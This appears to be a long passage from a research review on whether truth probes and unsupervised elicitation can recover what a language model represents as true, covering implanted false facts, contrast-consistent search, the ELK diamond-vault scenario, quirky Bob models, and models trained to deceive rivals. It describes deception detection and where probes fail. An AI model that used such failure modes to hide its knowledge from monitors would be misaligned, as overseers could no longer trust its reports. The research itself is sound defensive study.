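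After either prompting or fine-tuning, standard truth probes mostly classified the implanted fact as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. But when a second model argued against the implanted fact for four turns, the prompted model often abandoned it, while the fine-tuned model usually kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. The same difference appeared when the experimenters told the models to reason from first principles.

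So a claim can score as true even though the model easily abandons it. The prompt had turned "cakes bake at 450°F" into something like a story fact, and the probe responded to it as it would to a background fact. A truth score taken during role-play is ambiguous in the same way, since the probe may be responding to either kind of fact.

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether any direction could still distinguish the implanted falsehoods from true facts. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes on the correct labels, and tested the probes on held-out subjects. The probes identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. The probes' success on the other false facts could mean that the model retains some trace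 of the real facts. However, the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and one of the probes relied partly on how normal a text seemed. The results therefore do not necessarily show that the model disbelieves the false facts.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any fact in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to ten thousand false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it assumed. When they then gave the model new false facts, it answered simple questions as if those facts were true, without mentioning the prompt, 86 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the original model.

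A Jacobian lens translates activations from a model's middle layers into the words they would tend to produce. In the original model, a false fact in the prompt made words such as "false" and "mistaken" appear in the lens's output much more often than usual. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. The trained model still backed down under repeated challenge more often than models fine-tuned on a single fact.

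The original model's result seems to contradict Slocum and colleagues' finding that probes classified prompted facts as true. But the models and instruments differ, and a bare statement is less persuasive than the best of 20 prompts written to convince. Either way, training can change how a model treats part of its context. Sutradhar and Roger's model seems to have learned to treat whatever appears in the marked place as a fact about the world.

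### What stays when the character changes

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, gives a reason to expect role-play not to change the background facts a network represents. On this account, pre-training teaches the network many characters, and post-training provides evidence about which of them the Assistant is. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be wrong or may not have known better. A simulated Darwin's belief in the aether is a mistake of the first kind, because the network has the modern fact available and predicts that Darwin would say something else.

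For example, a model might be able to play both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character is lying, but the network still contains the results. Asking Bob would not reveal them, but a probe might find what Alice knows.

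Comparisons of models before and after post-training fit this account fairly well. Marks and colleagues cite work that breaks activations down into features and finds that these mostly keep their meaning through post-training. In one study, fewer than 1 percent of the features were specific to the post-trained model. The small lifts from prompts and persona fine-tuning also fit the account. So does the stability of the truth direction, which at layer 30 still had a cosine of 0.97 with the original after persona fine-tuning.

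Emergent misalignment is harder to explain this way. According to Marks and colleagues, training on bad medical advice makes it more likely that the Assistant is malicious or sarcastic. But a malicious character who denies the Holocaust can know that it happened, so the denial should still score as false. Instead, scores for such denials rose by 0.29 in Llama, and the truth direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the original. The new Assistant might be a character who sincerely believes the denials, but Darwin's sincere mistakes didn't produce a shift this large when the model played him. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that this training changes the network's worldview, whereas role-play selects a character that the network already contains.

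There may be an intermediate possibility. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads leads to a harmless probability problem, and tails leads to planning to poison a city's water. The model predicted the user's next word, the result of the toss. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. Over many versions of the experiment, the same model before post-training typically gave each side about 50 percent. One explanation they offer is *persona leakage*, in which the Assistant's traits affect text that isn't in its voice.

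A character's beliefs could leak into what the model represents as true in the same way. If all the fine-tuning text comes from one character, the network can reduce its loss without keeping that character's opinions separate from the facts, and this might shift the truth scores. An experimenter could test this by training a single model on two characters with opposing beliefs, such as a believer in the aether and a contemporary who rejects it. The model would then have to track which character holds which view, so the shift should shrink if leakage is the cause.

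## Whether truth can be found inside a model without labels

To fit a truth direction, researchers usually need statements that people have labelled true or false. This works for the locations of cities, but people can't label a statement if they don't know whether it is true. They may also label a common error as true, in which case the probe could learn what people believe rather than what is true. In 2022 Collin Burns proposed doing without labels, because truth has a structure that researchers can search for.

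Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Most properties of text don't follow rules like this. A long sentence usually stays long when negated, and a sentence about cats is still about cats. Burns expected few features inside a model to follow such rules. If so, a search for the ones that do would produce a short list that included what the model itself takes to be true.

Burns did not think this would work fully on the models of the time. He guessed that they represented roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing beyond that. His argument was about future models that have learned things people don't know. If such a model were given a series of questions that nobody can answer, each followed by the right answer, representing whether the answers so far are true would help it predict the next one, as in the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues. Burns put the chance at about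 75 to 80 percent that such models would represent truth in this way, or that developers could easily get them to.

Human writing contains no such series, which is a weak point. Burns suggested prompting the model to expect a truthful speaker with superhuman knowledge. But that speaker would be another simulated agent, so a feature that tracks the speaker's answers might still represent one viewpoint among many.

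### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned the idea into a method called contrast-consistent search. They took yes-or-no questions and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). From the activations for each "Yes" text they subtracted the average over all the "Yes" texts, and they did the same for the "No" texts. This should remove the difference between the two words and leave the difference between right and wrong answers. They then trained a probe p, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise

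loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, so that the probe doesn't simply answer 0.5 to everything. For the question "Does the Earth orbit the Sun?", some possible outputs give these losses:

| p("Yes" is true) | p("No" is true) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
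| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so the method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, which requires a few labels. They also outlined a way to identify the "true" end without labels, using statements joined by "and".

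"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested its label-free method on ten sets of questions and six models, all older than ChatGPT. The method's average accuracy was 71.2 percent, excluding one model that had trained on most of the test sets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. The method closed about a quarter of the gap between asking the models and training a probe with labels. Many researchers were surprised at the time that a search without labels could beat guessing at all.

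One experiment by Burns and colleagues bears more directly on the difference between what a model writes and what it represents. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. UnifiedQA behaved much the same when the earlier questions had correct answers, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model imitating errors while still representing the truth.

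Later work suggests that logical consistency contributed little to the method's success. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each term of the loss alone. The table shows average accuracy in percent over 30 random starting points.

| Statements about | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
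| Sizes of numbers | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Consistency alone is too easy to achieve, because along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, every statement gets a probability near 0.5 and the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Since the two texts in a pair differ in little except their last word and whether they are true, truth is often the largest source of variation left after the subtraction. Schouten and Bloem also found that the method did little better than guessing on some other sets of questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another.

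### Why any sorting of statements can reach zero loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind attacked the argument at its root. They proved that for any way of sorting questions into two groups, there is a probe that sorts them that way with a loss of zero. A coin toss will do:

| Question | Sorted by truth: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Sorted by coin: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss in both cases |
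| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the Earth orbit the Sun? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Denver in Vietnam? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

For the first question, the coin's loss is (0 − (1 − 1))² + min(0, 1)² = 0. The probe is wrong about the Earth, but its answers to the statement and its negation are confident and don't contradict each other. Three questions allow 2³ = 8 sortings with zero loss, and a thousand allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, because the loss checks each answer only against its own negation, not against the answers to other questions.

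The proof means that the loss doesn't favour truth over other features that pass the test. If the method finds truth, this is because truth happens to stand out in the activations. The proof doesn't show that a model contains a feature for each sorting, or that a linear probe could find it. Burns had claimed only that few of the features a model actually has would pass.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how the probe behaves when another feature of the text stands out. They took film reviews, which the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the end of the rest. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent. Many of the probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word instead, but others trained the same way from different random starts did not. Two standard methods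 of grouping data, which ignore consistency, also sorted the texts by the added word.

### Alice's opinion

Film reviews don't normally end with an unrelated word like "Banana", so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The text introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and added that everybody agrees with her and copies her answers. After each review, it stated Alice's opinion, randomly chosen as positive or negative, and ended with "I think it is" followed by one of those two words. All of the methods that used no labels predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's sentiment badly. With a version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes predicted it.

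This seems to show that a method that searches for truth can find a character's belief instead. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may instead just detect whether the word attributed to Alice matches the last word of the text. The probes for Noor's belief about the milk had a similar weakness. The prompt is also a problem, because if everybody copies Alice, her opinion is the best prediction of what the speaker will say next. The probe may therefore have found the expected answer rather than a belief that the model attributes to her.

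In a subtler version, Alice sorted short texts by topic. The prompt said that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, and it included two examples. The probe then had to judge her answer to a final text. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and right answers about everything else. The two standard grouping methods mostly gave the correct topic, and probes on the instruction-trained T5 did not pick up Alice's wrong answers.

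Here the text contained no word for Alice's answer that the probe could match, so this is better evidence that the method can recover something a model has inferred about a character. But the final sentence was "Alice says" followed by a choice. If Alice always gets companies wrong, a text in which she gets one wrong accurately reports what she says, and a probe that classifies it as true is arguably correct. The result would have been easier to interpret if the last line had stated the topic in the narrator's voice.

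The DeepMind team also looked for the same effect in less artificial text but didn't find it. They assembled statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, expecting some probes to follow that stance. Most of the probes were inaccurate and disagreed with one another. The team suggested several explanations, including a bug, a model too weak to notice the pattern, and a mistaken hypothesis. Most team members still thought it 90 to 95 percent likely that such methods can pick up other agents' beliefs, though they were less confident than before the experiment. So in 2023 the clear cases all came from prompts that made a character's opinion unusually prominent.

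### A few truth-like features, or one for every agent?

Burns had expected a search to find more than one candidate, perhaps between two and eight. He thought there would be few because only a few truth-like features are useful for nearly all text. Representing whether a statement is true, or whether a typical person would think so, often helps a model predict text, but representing whether Bill Gates would think so rarely helps unless the text mentions him. Researchers could find one candidate, then search for another uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had them all.

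He also proposed a way to choose between the candidate features. On a question too hard for any human, a feature for human opinion should give a probability near 0.5, because people don't know the answer, while a feature for what the model takes to be true should give one near 0 or 1. He would not worry much about even 1,024 candidates, because ten yes-or-no facts could in principle single out one of them (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

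Farquhar and colleagues expected far more candidates for the truth. Representing what different political groups, cultures, believers in various superstitions and famous people think helps a model predict text from the internet, and a network can represent many more features than it has dimensions. They added that a very capable model might simulate other superhuman agents, which would also be confident about hard questions. For example, it might simulate an agent that disagrees with it on only one point, to consider what would follow if it were wrong about that point.

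The number of candidates may matter less than where they disagree. Ten questions are enough to choose among 1,024 candidates only if each question eliminates half of those remaining and people know the right answer. If two candidates agree on everything people can check, checking cannot distinguish them, even if they are the only two.

Burns's position is easier to defend if a model stores one version of reality with exceptions for particular speakers. Most viewpoints would then be absent from the activations until the text made them relevant, so a neutral prompt would leave few viewpoints to choose from. But a neutral prompt is hard to find. On TruthfulQA, the unlabelled methods became more accurate with Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. We can't tell from the loss alone whether the prompt with or without those instructions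 shows what the model represents as true.

Another researcher replied to Burns that how simply a model represents truth matters more than whether a probe has labels. If truth can be read linearly from the activations, while working out what would merely sound true takes several more steps, a simple probe will tend to find truth with or without labels. If the two are equally simple, neither kind of probe is reliable. The researcher thought truth would probably be simpler, at least until models were some way beyond human level, but found Burns's argument for this unconvincing.

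### What would change the critics' minds

The DeepMind team named three results that would make them much more hopeful about methods of this kind:

- a demonstration, from the model's internal workings, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates
- a loss that uses no labels and whose logic gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge
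- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a search has found

A structural difference between truth and other features would matter most, because researchers could then search for it directly. In a talk on *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, one of the team suggested looking for such differences. The evidence since then is mixed. In experiments by Steele and colleagues, belief and reality had separate routers but a shared format, so they differed in how the model selected a value. However, the fact in question came from the story, not from the model's background knowledge. For background facts, Sturgeon and colleagues describe a model playing a persona as in an intermediate state, neither straightforwardly honest nor deceptive. That is hard to reconcile with cleanly separate stores for facts and the persona's beliefs.

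*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports more encouraging results. Probes, some of them trained without labels, could still recover the right answer in contexts where a model had learned to answer falsely. But the researchers knew the right answers and could check which probes had worked, so the third condition is still not met.

### Labels that predict one another

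The best-known recent method doesn't use activations at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a pre-trained model label a whole set of statements and look for the labels that fit together best. They score a set of labels as

score = α × Σ log p(label | its statement, all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To compute the sum, they show the model all the labelled statements except one and ask it to predict the missing label. If the labels follow a single idea that the model has learned, such as whether a piece of arithmetic is correct, each label is easy to predict from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would also be easy to predict, so the score subtracts a point for each contradiction, such as two different answers to one sum both counting as right. The search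 begins with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on its own labels.

The table compares the accuracy of this method, Internal Coherence Maximization, with that of contrast-consistent search and of Llama models fine-tuned on external labels.

| Task | Model's own labels | Labels from outside | Contrast-consistent search |
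| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

On another task, the model had to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man. It was right 79.7 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for people. This result is evidence against the idea that such methods can recover only what a human would say. The model had evidently learned a pattern in many people's writing that few readers notice, as in the example of the diaries and ledgers.

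The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and it performed as well on average as one trained with human labels. An earlier summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported a similar experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both accounts, the researchers acknowledge that the method can find only concepts already prominent in the model. When they defined the "better" of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, the method did no better than guessing.

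Wen and colleagues offer the requirement that labels predict one another as their answer to DeepMind's criticism that many features are consistent. The requirement rules out labels assigned by coin toss, since one toss doesn't help predict the next, but it allows a coherent viewpoint, because the opinions of a flat-Earther or a party loyalist also predict one another. All the labels come from the model's predictions, whereas in 2022 Burns, a coauthor of this work, had avoided relying on a model's outputs because they mostly predict what people would say. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes the success of such methods to a preference for short descriptions. If that is right, they share a weakness with the argument for one reality with exceptions, because the shortest description may start from a popular error.

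The results also required a less complex method than it first seemed. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. On the same tasks, this alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Feeding the model's answers back in as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100 percent. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from showing the model what kind of task it faced.

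They also found that some information about the right answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA test. The rule against contradictions grouped answers by their correct labels. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to one question about European cities, and the rule made the model accept or reject all four together. If the model recognized one as obviously wrong, it had to reject the others too. The leak can't explain the whole result, since Wen and colleagues report only moderately lower accuracy on TruthfulQA without the rule. But when Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code on the task of choosing replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent.

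### When truth isn't the most prominent feature

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy because truth is usually the most prominent feature of the statements in them. They built harder tests for several methods, including contrast-consistent search and a simplified variant of the 2025 method. They also included "easy-to-hard" probes, which learn from labelled comparisons of two numbers and then judge harder questions.

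In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was given a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt said that a character, similar to Alice, agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The character's opinion evidently interfered with the methods much more than the style of the text did.

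Another test used real political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, chosen so that political leaning did not predict truth. When the prompt asked about truth, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. This result is closer to what the DeepMind team looked for but did not find in 2023, and it did not require inserting an opinion into the text. It still does not quite show a simulated agent's belief, because a probe can sort statements into left and right without representing what anyone on either side thinks is true.

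The exception was probes that combined the votes of many directions. This resembles Burns's plan of listing several candidates and then choosing among them. Canavan and colleagues had hoped that at least one prominent feature would be the right one, and in some versions they gave more weight to directions that did well on the easy number comparisons. But the combinations that avoided political leaning did not reliably avoid other distractions, such as how toxic a comment was when the question was about its sexual content. The candidates were random directions or the directions of greatest variation, so filtering them more strictly first might work better.

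In many practical uses, researchers would also have few examples of what they want to detect. When at least 99 percent of the computer commands used for training were safe, no unlabelled method ranked safe commands above malicious ones more than 75 percent of the time. A probe trained on the labelled number comparisons ranked them correctly 87 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67 percent on the 8-billion-parameter version.

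The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but most methods were about equally confident about both. According to a later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the method that fed a model's answers back in as examples labeled all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are coherent and predict one another well, as the labels of any consistent political viewpoint would. If only the model could have answered the questions, nobody could have noticed the error.

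## Whether truth is easier to recover than belief when labels are available

Labels can expose errors like that one if somebody knows the right answers. They also let researchers compare truth with belief by training one probe on what is true and another on what somebody believes, then seeing which works better.

The result depends on whether the belief belongs to a described character such as Anna, a persona such as Darwin, or the model itself. Researchers use "the model's own belief" to mean, roughly, what the model represents as true regardless of who is speaking. That belief is especially hard to distinguish from truth because the two differ only where the model is wrong.

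"Easier" could mean several things:

- how many labels a probe needs, and who can supply them
- how early in the layers the property becomes readable
- whether a probe trained on some topics works on others
- whether its readings stay the same when the prompt changes
- whether an answer key exists for checking new readings

Truth could plausibly be easier to recover than belief. The Earth's orbit matters in textbooks, news reports and arguments with flat-Earthers, so a model might represent it in much the same way in all of them. A probe trained on one kind of text might then work on the others. Researchers can also check the probe's outputs against reference works.

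Experimenters can check a character's belief more thoroughly than they can check facts about the world. The author of a story decides what happened and who saw it, so there is a right answer about what a character believes, even though the events are invented. A program can generate as many such stories as an experimenter wants, with every label correct. Nobody can produce labels known to be correct for facts beyond human knowledge, where a truth probe would be most useful.

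### Two reporters that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a situation in which no number of labels can separate truth from belief. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's current picture and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predictor can predict that video correctly only if it somehow represents the tampering, so the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

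They therefore train a *reporter*, an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations, on videos of events simple enough for people to judge. Two very different reporters would answer correctly on all of these videos. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and answers with that.

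| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture | Diamond | It is gone | It is there |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and the reporters agree on both. The reporters disagree about the faked picture, which people would label wrongly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal to compare a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which a hacked camera shows the same picture, and to reward reporters that are sensitive to the difference. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds because its answer depends only on the picture.

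Mistakes by the labellers make the problem worse. Suppose they judge 1,000 videos and get ten wrong. The direct translator matches 990 of the labels, but the human simulator makes the same mistakes as the labellers and matches all 1,000, so training would favour it.

The human simulator reports what an imagined person watching the video would believe. The problem is therefore a version of the question about truth and belief in which the wrong answer is the belief of the same people who provide the labels.

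### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

Researchers can study a milder version of the problem by training a model to give wrong answers to questions they can answer themselves. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and makes a systematic error when the name is Bob. In the arithmetic set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 37 + 15 is 62. In another set, he thinks a region's largest city is its capital.

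The team trained linear probes to predict the correct answers in Alice's texts, then applied them to Bob's. In Alice's texts, the truth is the same as the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could have learned either. Testing the probe on Bob's texts can show which it learned, because the two differ there.

The scores here and below are ranking scores, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means that the probe gets the order exactly backwards. Mallen and colleagues reported how much of the possible improvement a probe achieved:

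gap recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers in his texts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's texts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in Bob's texts. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then recovered 75 percent of the gap, scoring 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

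These results come from the middle layers. Early layers held little information about the answer, and in later layers the probes sometimes matched the model's output instead of the truth. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on the kind of text it had trained on. This rule needs no labels from Bob's texts. When the questions used a mixture of ten or more wordings instead of one, the share of the gap recovered on Mistral 7B fell from 87 to 83 percent for the best method and from 67 percent to about zero for contrast-consistent search.

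So truth remained largely readable while the models gave a persona's wrong answers. But the wrong answers may also be readable while the models give the right ones. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's texts and tested on Alice's texts did not simply follow the model's output either. Some of what determines Bob's answers is probably readable whoever is speaking, since it includes facts such as the size of a city.

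The 2023 study also tested a method for detecting when a model was answering as Bob, without examples of Bob's texts, and it scored about 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a much wider range of such detectors. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked on all models and tasks.

### When truth and the expected answer share their labels

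Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the ambiguity in Alice's texts directly. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell the true value to an ally who asks for it and the false value to a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on this game until it gave rivals the false value every time.

A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the final layer. One might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But the probe's training labels describe the answer the game requires just as well as they describe the truth. With rivals the two are opposites, so

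score as a truth probe + score as a required-answer probe = 1

and the same probe scores 0.994 at detecting the required answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, always using the secret value as the label, it scored 1.000 on the same activations. As in the quirky models, the probes trained on allies alone had worked in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

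Checking a probe on trusted examples doesn't remove the ambiguity. In a related test, Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and compared two truth probes. Both were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The better training method also needs correct labels for cases in which the model lies, which the owners of the vault don't have. Because the prompt states the secret value, the successful probe may be detecting a copy of a fact from the story. The case where the model has to infer the value remains untested, because no model reliably deceived rivals in that version.

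### Probes that failed on "not"

A probe trained on labelled statements can learn the wrong thing even when the model isn't lying. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30b using thousands of labelled statements about animals, cities, inventions and similar topics. The probes worked fairly well on topics they had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of the probes' accuracy over three late layers, in percent.

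| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Negated, after training on affirmative statements only | 37–41 | 43–56 |
| Negated, after adding negations from the other topic to the training | 53–60 | 57–63 |

Accuracy on negated facts was below 50 percent, so the probes often labelled a negation the same way as the original sentence. They did only a little better after training on the affirmative version of every test statement and on several hundred other negations. (Contrast-consistent search did no better than 57 percent on the same kind of material, mostly because it learned which sentences contained a negation.)

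Later probes have largely solved this problem for simple facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, partly a reply to Levinstein and Herrmann, attributes the failure to weaker models rather than to the probes. However, it set a low standard for success, counting any score above 0.5. Layer depth also matters, since the early-layer probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* mostly detected negation. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of their model.

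The most effective remedy was to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Kumar and colleagues fitted a truth direction this way, and it scored 1.0 on both kinds of statement. On 200 new statements, it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models.

This doesn't answer a more general worry that Levinstein and Herrmann had. A probe learns to predict its labels, and people can reliably label only statements that are settled and unambiguous. Among such statements, the true ones are all commonly believed, and they are the same ones that can be easily verified online and that scientists accept. Researchers can easily add negations to the training set, but they can't add true statements that no expert accepts, because nobody would know how to label them.

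Truth probes also transfer only partly to other kinds of question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that in Llama-3.1-8B, truth became readable in early to middle layers for statements about where cities are, but only in later layers for arithmetic and for claims such as how many of five cities are in Germany. It also found that probes got considerably worse as a claim required more steps to check, and that telling the model to judge correctness changed the truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and proposes that some directions are general while others work only for particular types. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that a single direction captures much of the signal for whether an answer is right, but that non-linear probes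 consistently capture more.

Nearby text can also affect the readings. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put other sentences before the one they were probing. The readings changed when those sentences supported or contradicted the statement, as they should, but often also when the sentences were irrelevant to its truth.

### Finding the truth in a persona's answers

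Personas provide a harder test of stability. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half were true answers from the ordinary assistant, and half were false answers from personas such as a flat-Earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*.

A probe could separate these answers just by detecting the persona's system prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers to each question after the persona's prompt, as if the persona had given them. Two further tests separated truth from other things a probe might detect:

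- The prompt describes a persona who privately believes something false, for instance that 7 × 6 is 13, and may or may not say so.
- The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to choose between "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

The table shows ranking scores on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight earlier probes and for a new one.

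| What the probe trained on | Answers after their own prompts | All answers after the persona's prompt | Private false belief | Square brackets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple statements as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
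| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the square brackets, nearly all of the earlier probes rated a wrong answer that followed instructions as more truthful than a right answer that didn't. In most training sets, the honest answer is also the one that follows instructions. The new probe's training set included questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so its perfect score with the square brackets is unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 on the personas' answers is more informative, because its training set included no personas.

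This is good evidence that a model playing a flat-Earther still carries information about the Earth's shape. It also suggests that some earlier readings during role-play measured something other than this information. The probe trained on plain text did badly here, although Sturgeon and colleagues found that a similar probe worked nearly as well in chat format as in plain text. They tested it on simple statements, whereas the answers here came from models in conversation.

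The probe may have benefited from the more careful tone of the true answers, which were written in the assistant's voice. It did worst on fictional personas, perhaps because a question about British law has a different right answer inside *1984*. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all of the team's tests for confounding properties almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the personas' answers, so there must be other confounding properties that nobody has identified.

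### The model's own belief

von Klinski and colleagues describe their target as the model's "default belief", meaning what the assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. To measure it, they asked each question five times. They then discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so in their data the default belief and the truth always have the same label. A test that distinguished them would keep the questions on which the assistant is consistently wrong and check whether the probe's readings agree with the assistant or with the world.

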